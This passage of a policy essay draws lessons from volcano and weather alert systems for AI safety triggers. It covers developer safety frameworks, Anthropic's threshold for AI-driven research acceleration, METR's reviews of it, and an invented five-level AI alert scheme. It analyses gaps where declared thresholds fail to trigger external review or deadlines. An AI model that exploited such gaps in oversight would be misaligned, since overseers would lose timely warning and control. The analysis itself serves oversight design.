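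### Whether people stop listening

The usual fear about false alarms is that people will ignore the next alarm. The best evidence on this comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the recent false alarm rate was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. The most natural explanation is that people heard warnings and ignored them, but the study could not observe this.

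Dow and Cutter found no such effect in *Crying Wolf* (1998). They surveyed people on the coast of the Carolinas in 1996, when officials ordered evacuations for two hurricanes within about two months. Those who thought the first order had been unnecessary did not give that as an important reason for staying the second time.

The two findings may not conflict. Most American tornado warnings are false alarms, and people in some areas hear several a year. Hurricane evacuations are rarer, and people can follow the storm on television and see why the forecast changed. LeClerc and Joslyn tested the effect directly in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no clear difference to whether they followed the advice. They followed it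 more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast also gave the probability of frost.

Occasional false alarms probably do little harm if people can see the reasons for them, but frequent ones probably reduce trust. Evaluators should therefore use their highest alert level sparingly. They can use a lower level more freely, as long as readers understand that it means only that something has changed.

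### Nevado del Ruiz: the price of waiting for certainty

Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, became restless in late 1984, and in September 1985 a steam explosion sent a mudflow down one of its valleys. In October, scientists published a hazard map that showed the town of Armero in the path of future mudflows. Some officials and newspapers called the map alarmist.

On 13 November, ash fell on Armero in the afternoon, and officials told residents to stay calm. The volcano erupted shortly after nine that evening. The eruption was not large, but it melted enough ice to send mudflows down the valleys. They took more than two hours to reach the town, long enough for residents to walk to higher ground. More than 20,000 of Armero's roughly 29,000 residents died.

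The scientists correctly identified the danger and its location but could not predict the date. The authorities were still waiting for certainty when the eruption began. Barry Voight, who proposed the failure forecast method, later studied the disaster and concluded that they had been unwilling to accept the economic cost and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

Keeping Armero empty from September onwards would have been very expensive, and nobody could have said then how long the evacuation would last. Colombia's failure to take cheaper measures is much harder to excuse. A few people with radios could have watched the upper valleys, and the town could have agreed on a siren and practised walking to the hills. By the cost and loss rule, even a 1% chance of losing the town would have justified these measures, which would have made two hours enough time to reach safety.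 Officials acted as if their only options were a full evacuation or nothing.

### Campi Flegrei: fourteen years at yellow

Campi Flegrei, a volcanic basin that includes the western part of Naples, has had decades of unrest, compared with about a year at Armero. It is probably the closest volcanic match to the trend in AI, because the signs have been growing for years and no single sign has shown whether an eruption is coming.

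*What to know*, from the official Italian safety campaign Io non rischio, notes that the last eruption was in 1538, after the ground had risen by as much as 19 metres in two years. The present uplift is far slower, reaching about a metre in the 16 years after it began in 2006. In 2012 the authorities raised the alert from green to yellow, the second of four levels. According to Io non rischio, they did so because changes in the ground, gases and earthquakes had persisted, not because of any one event.

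The levels above yellow could be extremely disruptive. Regione Campania's *Campi Flegrei* reports that about 500,000 people live in the red zone, which pyroclastic flows could reach, and all of them would have to leave in the final phase. Blitz quotidiano's *Campi Flegrei, cosa cambia con l’allerta arancione* explains that yellow mainly means close monitoring and keeping emergency plans up to date, while orange would normally start the "pre-alarm" phase.

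In October 2023 the Major Risks Commission, whose experts had met at L'Aquila in 2009, considered whether to raise the alert at Campi Flegrei from yellow to orange. It did not recommend orange, but it told the government to prepare for a possible need to move quickly above yellow, because the evidence that magma was involved had grown stronger (L'Unione Sarda, *Campi Flegrei, Musumeci*). The commission met again in March 2024 with foreign experts, and the alert stayed at yellow (Cronache della Campania, *Campi Flegrei, the alert remains yellow*, 2024).

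The commission had found a way to report that the danger had grown without raising the alert to the next level, but anyone who looked only at the colour would have missed the warning.

Italy later changed the alert scale. Dipartimento della Protezione Civile's *Aggiornamento dei livelli di allerta per lo stato di attività del vulcano* (2025) splits yellow and orange into two steps each to show how far the volcano has moved from its normal state. Because unrest may not build gradually, the authorities can also go straight to red from any level.

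On 31 July 2026 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake shook the Campi Flegrei volcanic area. Domani's *Campi Flegrei, la notte più lunga dopo il terremoto* reported that it was the strongest there in 40 years, with 21 people injured and 22 families moved out of their homes. The alert stayed at yellow. Lucia Pappalardo, who directs the observatory that monitors the volcano, said the level would not rise but more earthquakes like it were to be expected, according to *Terremoti ai Campi Flegrei e Napoli Lucia Pappalardo* (2026) from Zazoom, an Italian news digest. A few days later Zazoom's *Allerta vulcanica ai Campi Flegrei cosa significano i livelli e le fasi* (2026) described the volcano as being in "medium disequilibrium".

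Giuseppe De Natale, a former director of the same observatory, was more pessimistic. Meletti (2026), in *Terremoto 4.7 in Italia, interviene il vulcanologo*, reports that De Natale, speaking for himself rather than his institute, said the activity had been growing since 1950 and the authorities should prepare for any scenario, including an eruption. Limoncelli (2026), in *Campi Flegrei, esperto avverte*, reports his reasoning that rising pressure underground makes both stronger earthquakes and an eruption more likely.

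Pappalardo and De Natale could both be right. The alert level describes how near an eruption seems, and the earthquake was not evidence that one was near. De Natale was talking about where 76 years of growing activity might lead. An alert level based on how near an eruption seems will always look too low to someone concerned with that longer trend.

The measurements are inconclusive because the trend depends on the period chosen. Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026), published on 1 December, puts the uplift at about 10 millimetres a month since February, twice the average for the 16 years after 2006. But the ground has risen about 34 centimetres since January 2025, so the uplift must have averaged roughly 18 millimetres a month before February. This year's uplift is therefore faster than the long-term average but slower than last year's. The observatory saw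 no sign of a significant change in the short term.

On the evidence so far, staying at yellow seems defensible. The ground rose far faster before the 1538 eruption than it is rising now, although one eruption is a weak basis for a rule. Orange would also be hard to sustain for years, and Guadeloupe showed how costly an open-ended emergency can be. But after fourteen years, people may stop noticing yellow, and the authorities may put off slow preparations until the colour changes.

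In November 2026 the Italian government published a decree for the Campi Flegrei volcano that provides one billion euros over ten years, with grants for housing and a special commissioner until 2036 (Montagna, 2026, *Bradisismo, pubblicato il Decreto Campi Flegrei*). Stronger houses would protect people from the earthquakes even if the volcano never erupts, so the government did not need to know whether it would erupt before spending the money.

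## Triggers based on trends in AI safety policies and law

By late 2026, developers were already treating some capability thresholds as crossed. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later, and in February 2026 it began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at computer hacking. Developers don't need a trend to justify safeguards against these dangers, because the models may already be good enough to do harm, but they do need to know whether the safeguards work.

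*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The main sign of danger from automated AI research is instead that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, probably in large part because of AI. If that continues, the other dangers could also arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for each.

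Several developers and regulators have adopted rules about future models. Most of these rules give warning that a model is approaching a threshold. A few are triggered by the pace of progress itself, and Anthropic has had to apply the one it adopted.

### Early warnings and forecasts

Google DeepMind builds some warning time into its tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets capability thresholds called critical capability levels. The company sets an alert threshold below each one, at a point where a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google responded by speeding up its work on safeguards.

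The right alert threshold depends on the pace of progress, so a threshold that was low enough can become too high if progress speeds up. If a company tests every three months and capabilities double every seven months, a model can improve by about a third between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 74% of the critical level. If capabilities double every 3.6 months, it should be no higher than 56%. If the company also needs nine months to prepare a safeguard, it has to set the threshold at about 10%.

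Anthropic used to have a fixed gap of this kind, a sixfold buffer. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. The company replaced it with informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic was honest about the uncertainty, but an informal estimate is easier to adjust than a fixed buffer when a model nears a threshold.

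The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the developer has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

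This is close to the calculation of time left, and it makes developers think about the next tier before any model reaches it. The rule has two weaknesses. A developer must give its full safety framework to the EU's AI Office but may publish only a summary, so outsiders may never see the estimate. The code also ties safeguards to reaching a tier rather than to a forecast of reaching it soon. A developer could forecast that it will reach the next tier in four months, admit that the safeguards will take nine, and still meet the forecasting requirement.

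The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Its red lines mark intolerable risks, and the yellow lines below them serve as early warnings. When the laboratory tested recent models that month, none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none reached it for hacking or for AI research that escapes human control.

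A yellow line separates models that are closer to danger from those that are further away. But it still applies to one model at a time, so it doesn't measure how quickly models are approaching the red line.

### Anthropic's rate threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes a rate threshold in its highest risk category for AI that improves itself. A model meets the threshold if it enables a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace continues for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. By the time the company could confirm it, progress would already have been five times as fast as in 2024 for months.

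Anthropic set a lower bar and allowed itself to act on a forecast. Under the version of its policy in force since 8 July 2026, either of two findings meets its threshold for automated AI research. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress that probably comes from automating AI research. The second finding requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".

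The pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

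Anthropic defines "double" as making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, which multiplies their combined effect by 9. Doubling the pace would fit two years of that progress into one, multiplying the effect by 81 (9 × 9) rather than 18.

The two comparisons give different results when progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capabilities index. Without AI, the gain would now be 5 points because good ideas are running out, but help from AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic said in July that it would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown might keep cancelling out the help from AI. It wants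 to detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The words "or expect" make the rule forward-looking, so Anthropic can act on plans, early results and forecasts. Benchmark scores measure how good a finished model is, but researchers did the work behind it months earlier. If Anthropic had to wait until several finished models established a faster trend, the next ones would already be in training.

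However, the definition gives no date or level of confidence. A company could say it expected a doubling whether it was 60% sure of one within three years or 95% sure of one by spring. An outsider would need to know which before deciding how quickly to prepare.

### METR's criticism of the February report

Before Anthropic declared the threshold met, it twice reported that the risk from automated research was low. METR reviewed both reports and agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but objected to Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

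In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review that May, METR wrote that the evidence did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, but the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

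METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had looked mainly for full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. An AI that does 60% of a research team's work wouldn't cross a capability threshold set at full automation, but it could still make the next model arrive much sooner.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. It advised Anthropic to improve the survey and publish more leading indicators. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted that much of Anthropic's case depended on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

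### The August report

By August, Anthropic was reporting on acceleration directly. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month has a section on the threshold, which the company had rewritten on 8 July, a week before the report's cutoff date for models. The new wording ruled out an interpretation that would have made the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic had a sensible reason for the change, but the timing will make it hard to convince outsiders that the rewrite was unrelated to the company's assessment of itself.

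METR's figure of 1.97 is technically consistent with Anthropic's public conclusion that the speed-up was below a factor of two. But Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader of the public version could have assumed the true figure was 1.2.

The difference is more about wording than about whether Anthropic broke its rule. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic was also fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, although it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

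### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the published version.

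METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The published evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index, and the estimate depends on how METR analysed the index.

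| Measurement | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range of estimates under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when METR included other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The figure of 1.4 is the best public reason to doubt the doubling. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores the misleading ones. The first explanation would support doubting the doubling, while the second would weaken that doubt, and we can't tell from the published figures which is right.

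Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with the same pace before and after it. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. When METR included the latest of them, the estimate rose to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card.

METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters for Anthropic's rule, which requires the trend to be likely to lead to even greater acceleration.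 Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other things.

Mowshowitz reports that the result surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's surprise counts slightly in favour of the finding, since the team was not trying to confirm what it already believed.

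### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

Ajeya Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had met its own definition of dramatic acceleration, because its progress had been about twice as fast for a year and AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra summarises the rule as a comparison with the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. But Anthropic also requires progress to be at double the pace it would now expect without AI, and METR's estimates make that harder to show. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before, so the actual pace is only about 1.6 times the pace without AI, well short of double.

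If AI's share stayed at 80%, the pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old pace to be double the rate without AI. That is near the top of METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The observed figures therefore suggested that the threshold had not been met, but they were too uncertain to rule it out. The 80% figure is also a guess, and a small change in it would affect this conclusion.

Cotra was probably right that Anthropic had met its definition, but the evidence was better for an expected doubling of the pace than for an observed one. Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones, AI was doing more of the research, and METR saw nothing that would obviously stop the acceleration. A company in that position would have good reason to expect the pace to double by either comparison.

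Cotra also worked out how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training, and AI researchers mainly improve the algorithms. In Anthropic's example, each normally improves threefold in a year, and doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain overall. If computing power still grew threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one year. Cotra's range is about two to three times the usual speed, to allow for uncertainty about the total speed-up and AI's share of it.

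Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, which in a simple economic model means

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays on its usual path, tripling the speed of research requires nine times the labour, and doubling it requires four times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work.

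Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. The reports are weak support, though, because METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on this kind of evidence.

### How Anthropic declared it

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of its securities filing. Together with the reports from the same months, those versions show how quickly the company's position changed.

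| Date | Document | Position on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | AI has sped up progress, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | First filing | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | Amended filing | This has already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress is about twice as fast as before |
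| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had based its decision on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on anything it had seen its current models do. This does not contradict the system card from the day before, because the card covered one model and the filing covered the direction of Anthropic's whole research programme.

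Anthropic was right to declare the threshold met on the basis of a forecast rather than wait for a model to cross it. It had just admitted that it had once recognised an acceleration only after it had happened, and it wrote in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

The forecast is much harder to assess. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from describing the forecasts it had seen for future models. Officials at Pinatubo could not check the science, but they could plan around "within 2 weeks". Anthropic's forecast of a dramatic acceleration gave readers no period to plan around.

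### What changed in practice

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes Anthropic's earlier policy as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive explained that promises by a single company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

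The policy in force in November separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's plan for automated research includes ambitious security projects, detailed records of all critical AI development, and systematic checks on how its models behave. The company also intends to get better at bypassing its own safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so.

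These measures are substantial, but the declaration did not prompt all of them. In April, seven months before it declared the threshold met, Anthropic reported that it had already launched the security projects. This is the right order for safeguards that take a long time to build, because the company started before it needed them.

The industry-wide recommendations are far more demanding. Under them, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even the most capable governments could not steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly read the October filing as a sign that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

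Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. Anthropic is unlikely to have that evidence while several companies are close behind one another.

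Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met the threshold for automated AI R&D may not have triggered outside review, the firmest obligation attached to that threshold. Anthropic must arrange a full external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. It defines a model as highly capable if it "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D". But the company said that it had met the threshold because of expected models and its overall pace, and that its newest released model had not. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having a highly capable model.

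The reporting deadlines have a similar gap. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so after August the next was due by February 2027 whatever the company declared. It must publish an extra analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. That deadline also depends on a particular model, so a finding about the trend does not trigger it, even though the trend was the reason for the declaration.

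Anthropic could close both gaps by stating that a finding based on expected progress counts the same as a finding about a model. Without that change, expected progress can set off the trigger, but most of the duties attached to it don't apply until a model exists.

On 10 November, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more. The declaration had very little immediate formal effect, since it did not require the company to pause, delay a release or meet a new security standard by a set date. Its main effect was that governments, investors and other developers learned that a leading company expected AI to speed up AI development dramatically.

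A trigger with such mild consequences makes it easier for a company to be candid about a forecast. If meeting the threshold had meant stopping work, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for certainty, and "expect" would have been the easiest word in the definition to dispute. But the warning helps only if someone uses the time it provides.

The threshold was also late for a first warning. Anthropic tied its most demanding plans for automated research to a doubling of the pace, and had no formal step for a pace 1.3 or 1.5 times the usual one. The company acknowledges in its policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, may be sensible.

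## Choosing the levels and the rules for moving between them

An evaluator who adds earlier steps to a threshold like Anthropic's creates a scale of alert levels. Volcano observatories have designed many such scales. *VALID*, a database from the international association of volcanologists (IAVCEI), lists 92 schemes from 32 countries. About 29% link their levels to evacuations, closures or limits on land use.

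Scientists mostly designed these schemes without asking the people who would have to act on them. New Zealand's scientists did ask when they revised their scheme in 2014, and they faced most of the choices an AI evaluator would face.

### What the levels describe

New Zealand's old scheme had one scale for volcanoes that erupt often and another for volcanoes that had long been quiet. The first scale had only one level for unrest, and one scientist complained that once a volcano reached it, the level could not rise again until the volcano erupted.

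For *Communicating the status of volcanic activity* (2014), Potter, Jolly and colleagues interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users of the alerts, such as emergency managers and aviation officials, and spent more than two years observing how the scientists chose a level. They identified five things the levels could describe, and eight users and nine scientists ranked these from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

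| Basis for the levels | What a higher level means | Users' average rank | Scientists' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed activity | The volcano is more active | 3.00 | 1.89 |
| Hazard | Dangerous flows or ash are more likely to reach a given place | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| Underlying process | Magma is closer to erupting | 3.00 | 2.78 |
| Risk | The volcano is more likely to harm people | 3.63 | 4.44 |
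| Mixture | More activity during unrest, then a larger danger area during an eruption | 2.63 | 3.11 |

The scientists clearly preferred observed activity, which needs the least interpretation. The users slightly preferred the mixture, but there were only eight of them, so the difference means little. Both groups ranked risk last, which surprised Potter and colleagues. They thought the uncertainty of any risk estimate had put people off.

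A scale that tracked the underlying process would tell users more about why a volcano was restless. But scientists had no accurate model for many of the volcanoes, and one user pointed out that understanding the process could take months, which might make the alert too late. An AI evaluator would have the same trouble with a scale that tracked how much AI was speeding up its own progress. METR could measure the pace of progress at Anthropic with more confidence than it could estimate how much of the change was due to AI.

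New Zealand adopted a single scale from 0 to 5 for all its volcanoes, based on observed activity, with a list of likely hazards beside each level. Two of the levels are for unrest. The designers left out forecasts, although most of the people interviewed wanted them. A forecast needs a time period, and no single period would suit every volcano. Some scientists also feared losing credibility if a forecast eruption did not happen.

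Forecasts went into written bulletins instead. But Potter and colleagues had found that some users didn't read a bulletin when the level hadn't changed, so they could miss a forecast that an eruption was imminent.

Scientists applied the scheme in 2019 at Whakaari, or White Island, a volcano that tourists visited by boat and helicopter. They raised its alert level from 1 to 2 on 18 November. 1News' *Court docs reveal alert level vote on day of Whakaari eruption* (2023) reports that they voted on 9 December to keep it at 2. The volcano erupted that day, and 22 people died, according to 1News' *Whakaari/White Island's volcanic alert level raised* (2025).

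The Level 2 alert, which means "moderate to heightened volcanic unrest", was accurate, but tours of White Island had continued. NZ Herald reported that government safety rules would have kept tourists away at Level 2 but didn't apply because the island was privately owned. In Newshub's *White Island eruption* (2020), the volcanologist Shane Cronin argued that people who heard the island was unsafe did not understand how unsafe it was.

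After the eruption, the level went up to 4 and came down to 3 the same day. The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* notes that the agency lowered the level in the same week its scientists thought another deadly eruption was increasingly likely. This confused many observers, but the scale was working as designed, because it described what the volcano was doing.

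An AI scale that described only the present would leave a similar gap, and developers need more notice than tour operators do. New Zealand's main reason for leaving out forecasts is also weaker for AI. The designers could not find one time period that suited every volcano, but an AI evaluator can compare the time left with the time each safeguard takes to prepare.

### How many levels to have

None of the people Potter and colleagues interviewed wanted more than six levels, and some wanted fewer. Specialists tend to add levels. In December 1989, ash from Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska, temporarily stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747. The head of the new Alaska Volcano Observatory then proposed a four-colour code for airlines. Fearnley and Beaven report that staff expanded it at a meeting into a six-by-six grid to satisfy every specialist, then went back to four colours.

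A level is worth having if someone would act differently when it is reached. Different users may therefore need different numbers of levels. The alert system for the Popocatépetl volcano in Mexico has seven levels for emergency managers and three for the public.

Each level should also have only one meaning. In the US scheme, "watch" and its aviation equivalent, orange, can mean either that an eruption is becoming more likely or that a fairly harmless one is under way. Fearnley and Beaven describe a pilot from Alaska who flew to Hawaii while Kilauea was at orange. The pilot expected to be diverted because of ash, but landed normally and later learned that the eruption was producing only a small plume. A pilot used to Hawaii's orange alerts might ignore one in Alaska.

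Numbered levels can mislead too. Potter and colleagues found that some users treated the steps as equal, as if going from 1 to 2 mattered as much as from 4 to 5. Most users still preferred numbers to colours or words. An evaluator who uses numbers should publish the rule that separates each level from the next.

### Fixed criteria or judgement

New Zealand's volcano scientists vote on the alert level. Potter and colleagues found that when activity was near a boundary between levels, some scientists voted against raising the level because they expected officials to overreact, while others voted to raise it because they wanted officials to act. Fearnley's *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (2011) found that US scientists also considered the social consequences when they chose a level.

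Written criteria for each alert level don't always prevent disagreement. New Zealand's old volcanic alert scheme listed the signs to expect at each level, and scientists sometimes delayed a decision while they argued about those signs. The new scheme dropped the list.

A computer can apply criteria without debate. University of Auckland's *Eruption alert system would have given 16 hours' warning at Whakaari* (2020) describes an automated system that researchers proposed after the disaster. Sixteen hours of warning would have been very valuable, but the figure was calculated after the eruption, and a method usually looks better on a case its designers already know about.

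AI evaluators can probably settle more in advance than volcanologists can, because they can write the rule as a comparison between two lengths of time. They will still need judgement to choose which trend to extend. A sensible compromise is to let the rule set the level unless the evaluator publishes a reason to depart from it. An evaluator who wanted to keep the level down to avoid a fuss would then have to defend that publicly.

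### One scale or several

Fearnley found that staff at the five US volcano observatories liked the common scheme because they could help at another observatory without learning a new scale, and that journalists and the government benefited from consistent terms. But the scheme could not cover every local danger, so Hawaii used a separate alert for volcanic gas. People in different states also understood the same level differently, and Fearnley concluded that the scheme was "not actually standard as applied".

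Volcanic alert levels have no worldwide standard except the colour code for aviation. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, from the World Organisation of Volcano Observatories (WOVO), explains that volcanoes, monitoring equipment and the needs of local people vary too much for a single standard. A common code suits aviation because pilots everywhere face the same danger from ash and can respond in the same way.

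Evaluators could use the same five definitions for every AI developer and every danger, and set a separate threshold and preparation time for each danger. If each developer wrote its own scale, readers couldn't compare them, and a developer could choose lenient definitions. The thresholds and preparation times need to vary by danger because some safeguards take weeks and others take years.

### Whether to use probabilities instead

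*Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* (Papale, 2017) argues that scientists should stop setting alert levels for volcanoes that threaten cities. Volcanic activity has no natural steps, so a change of level matters only because of the actions that people attach to it. A scientist who raises the level is therefore partly deciding whether people should leave their homes, a decision that officials make in most countries.

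Papale also objects that the criteria are vague. Words such as "slight", "intense" and "obvious" let scientists choose almost any level, and they can then be blamed for their choice. Announcing a definite level also suggests that they understand the volcano better than they do.

Papale proposes instead that scientists publish the probability of an eruption, with its uncertainty, and that officials decide what probability justifies each action. On each day of a 2014 exercise at Campi Flegrei, for example, scientists calculated the probability of an eruption within a week. Papale would keep levels for aviation, where diverting a flight costs little, and for thinly populated places. Officials could also use levels elsewhere if they defined the levels themselves.

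Preparation time matters under this approach too. Papale cites a retrospective analysis of the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius, which compared a simple cost and loss rule with one that allowed for the time an evacuation takes. The second rule justified evacuation at a probability 13% lower, and officials following it would have ordered the evacuation six days earlier.

Fearnley and Beaven replied in 2018, using 93 interviews with scientists and users at the US observatories. They agreed that alert levels put scientists in an awkward position, but doubted that anyone could fully separate science from decisions. Users wanted to know how urgent the situation was. One was frustrated that officials debated the wording of a statement when people just needed to know that something had changed. Fearnley and Beaven suggested a simpler scale that would show how much attention users should pay, supported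 by regular discussion between scientists and officials.

Papale is right that evaluators shouldn't decide alone what society does about a danger. But an official who receives a probability of 4% still has to work out whether that is high, and whoever answers that question has in effect created an alert level.

For AI, the evaluator could estimate the time left, the people who build the safeguard could estimate how long building it will take, and officials could decide in advance what should happen at each level. Comparing the two estimates would then determine the level, and anyone could check the comparison. If evaluators can later forecast reliable probabilities, they can publish those as well.

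### An illustrative scheme for AI

The five levels below are invented for illustration. The levels depend on how long a safeguard takes to prepare, compared with two estimates of the time left before a model crosses the threshold. The fast estimate uses the shortest doubling time that the evaluator finds credible, and the slow estimate uses the longest.

The last column applies the scheme to the earlier example, in which the threshold is a time horizon of 167 hours, the safeguard takes 12 months, and the doubling time is either 3.6 or 7 months.

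| Level | Rule | Meaning | Time horizon in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fast estimate is more than twice the preparation time | There is ample time, even if progress is fast | Below 1.6 hours |
| 2 | The fast estimate is less than twice the preparation time | A safeguard started now should be ready, but a long delay could make it late | 1.6 to 17 hours |
| 3 | The fast estimate is less than the preparation time | A safeguard started now may be late | 17 to 51 hours |
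| 4 | The slow estimate is also less than the preparation time | A safeguard started now will probably be late | 51 to 167 hours |
| 5 | A model has crossed the threshold | The safeguard is needed now | 167 hours or more |

When more than one rule applies, the highest level counts. The best model in the example has a horizon of 32 hours, which leaves 8.6 months on the fast estimate and 16.7 on the slow one. The 12-month preparation time falls between these estimates, so the alert is at Level 3 and the developer should start on the safeguard.

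An evaluator who knew only the older doubling time of seven months would have calculated 16.7 months for both estimates and set the alert at Level 2. Evidence of faster progress is therefore enough to raise the level, even without a new model.

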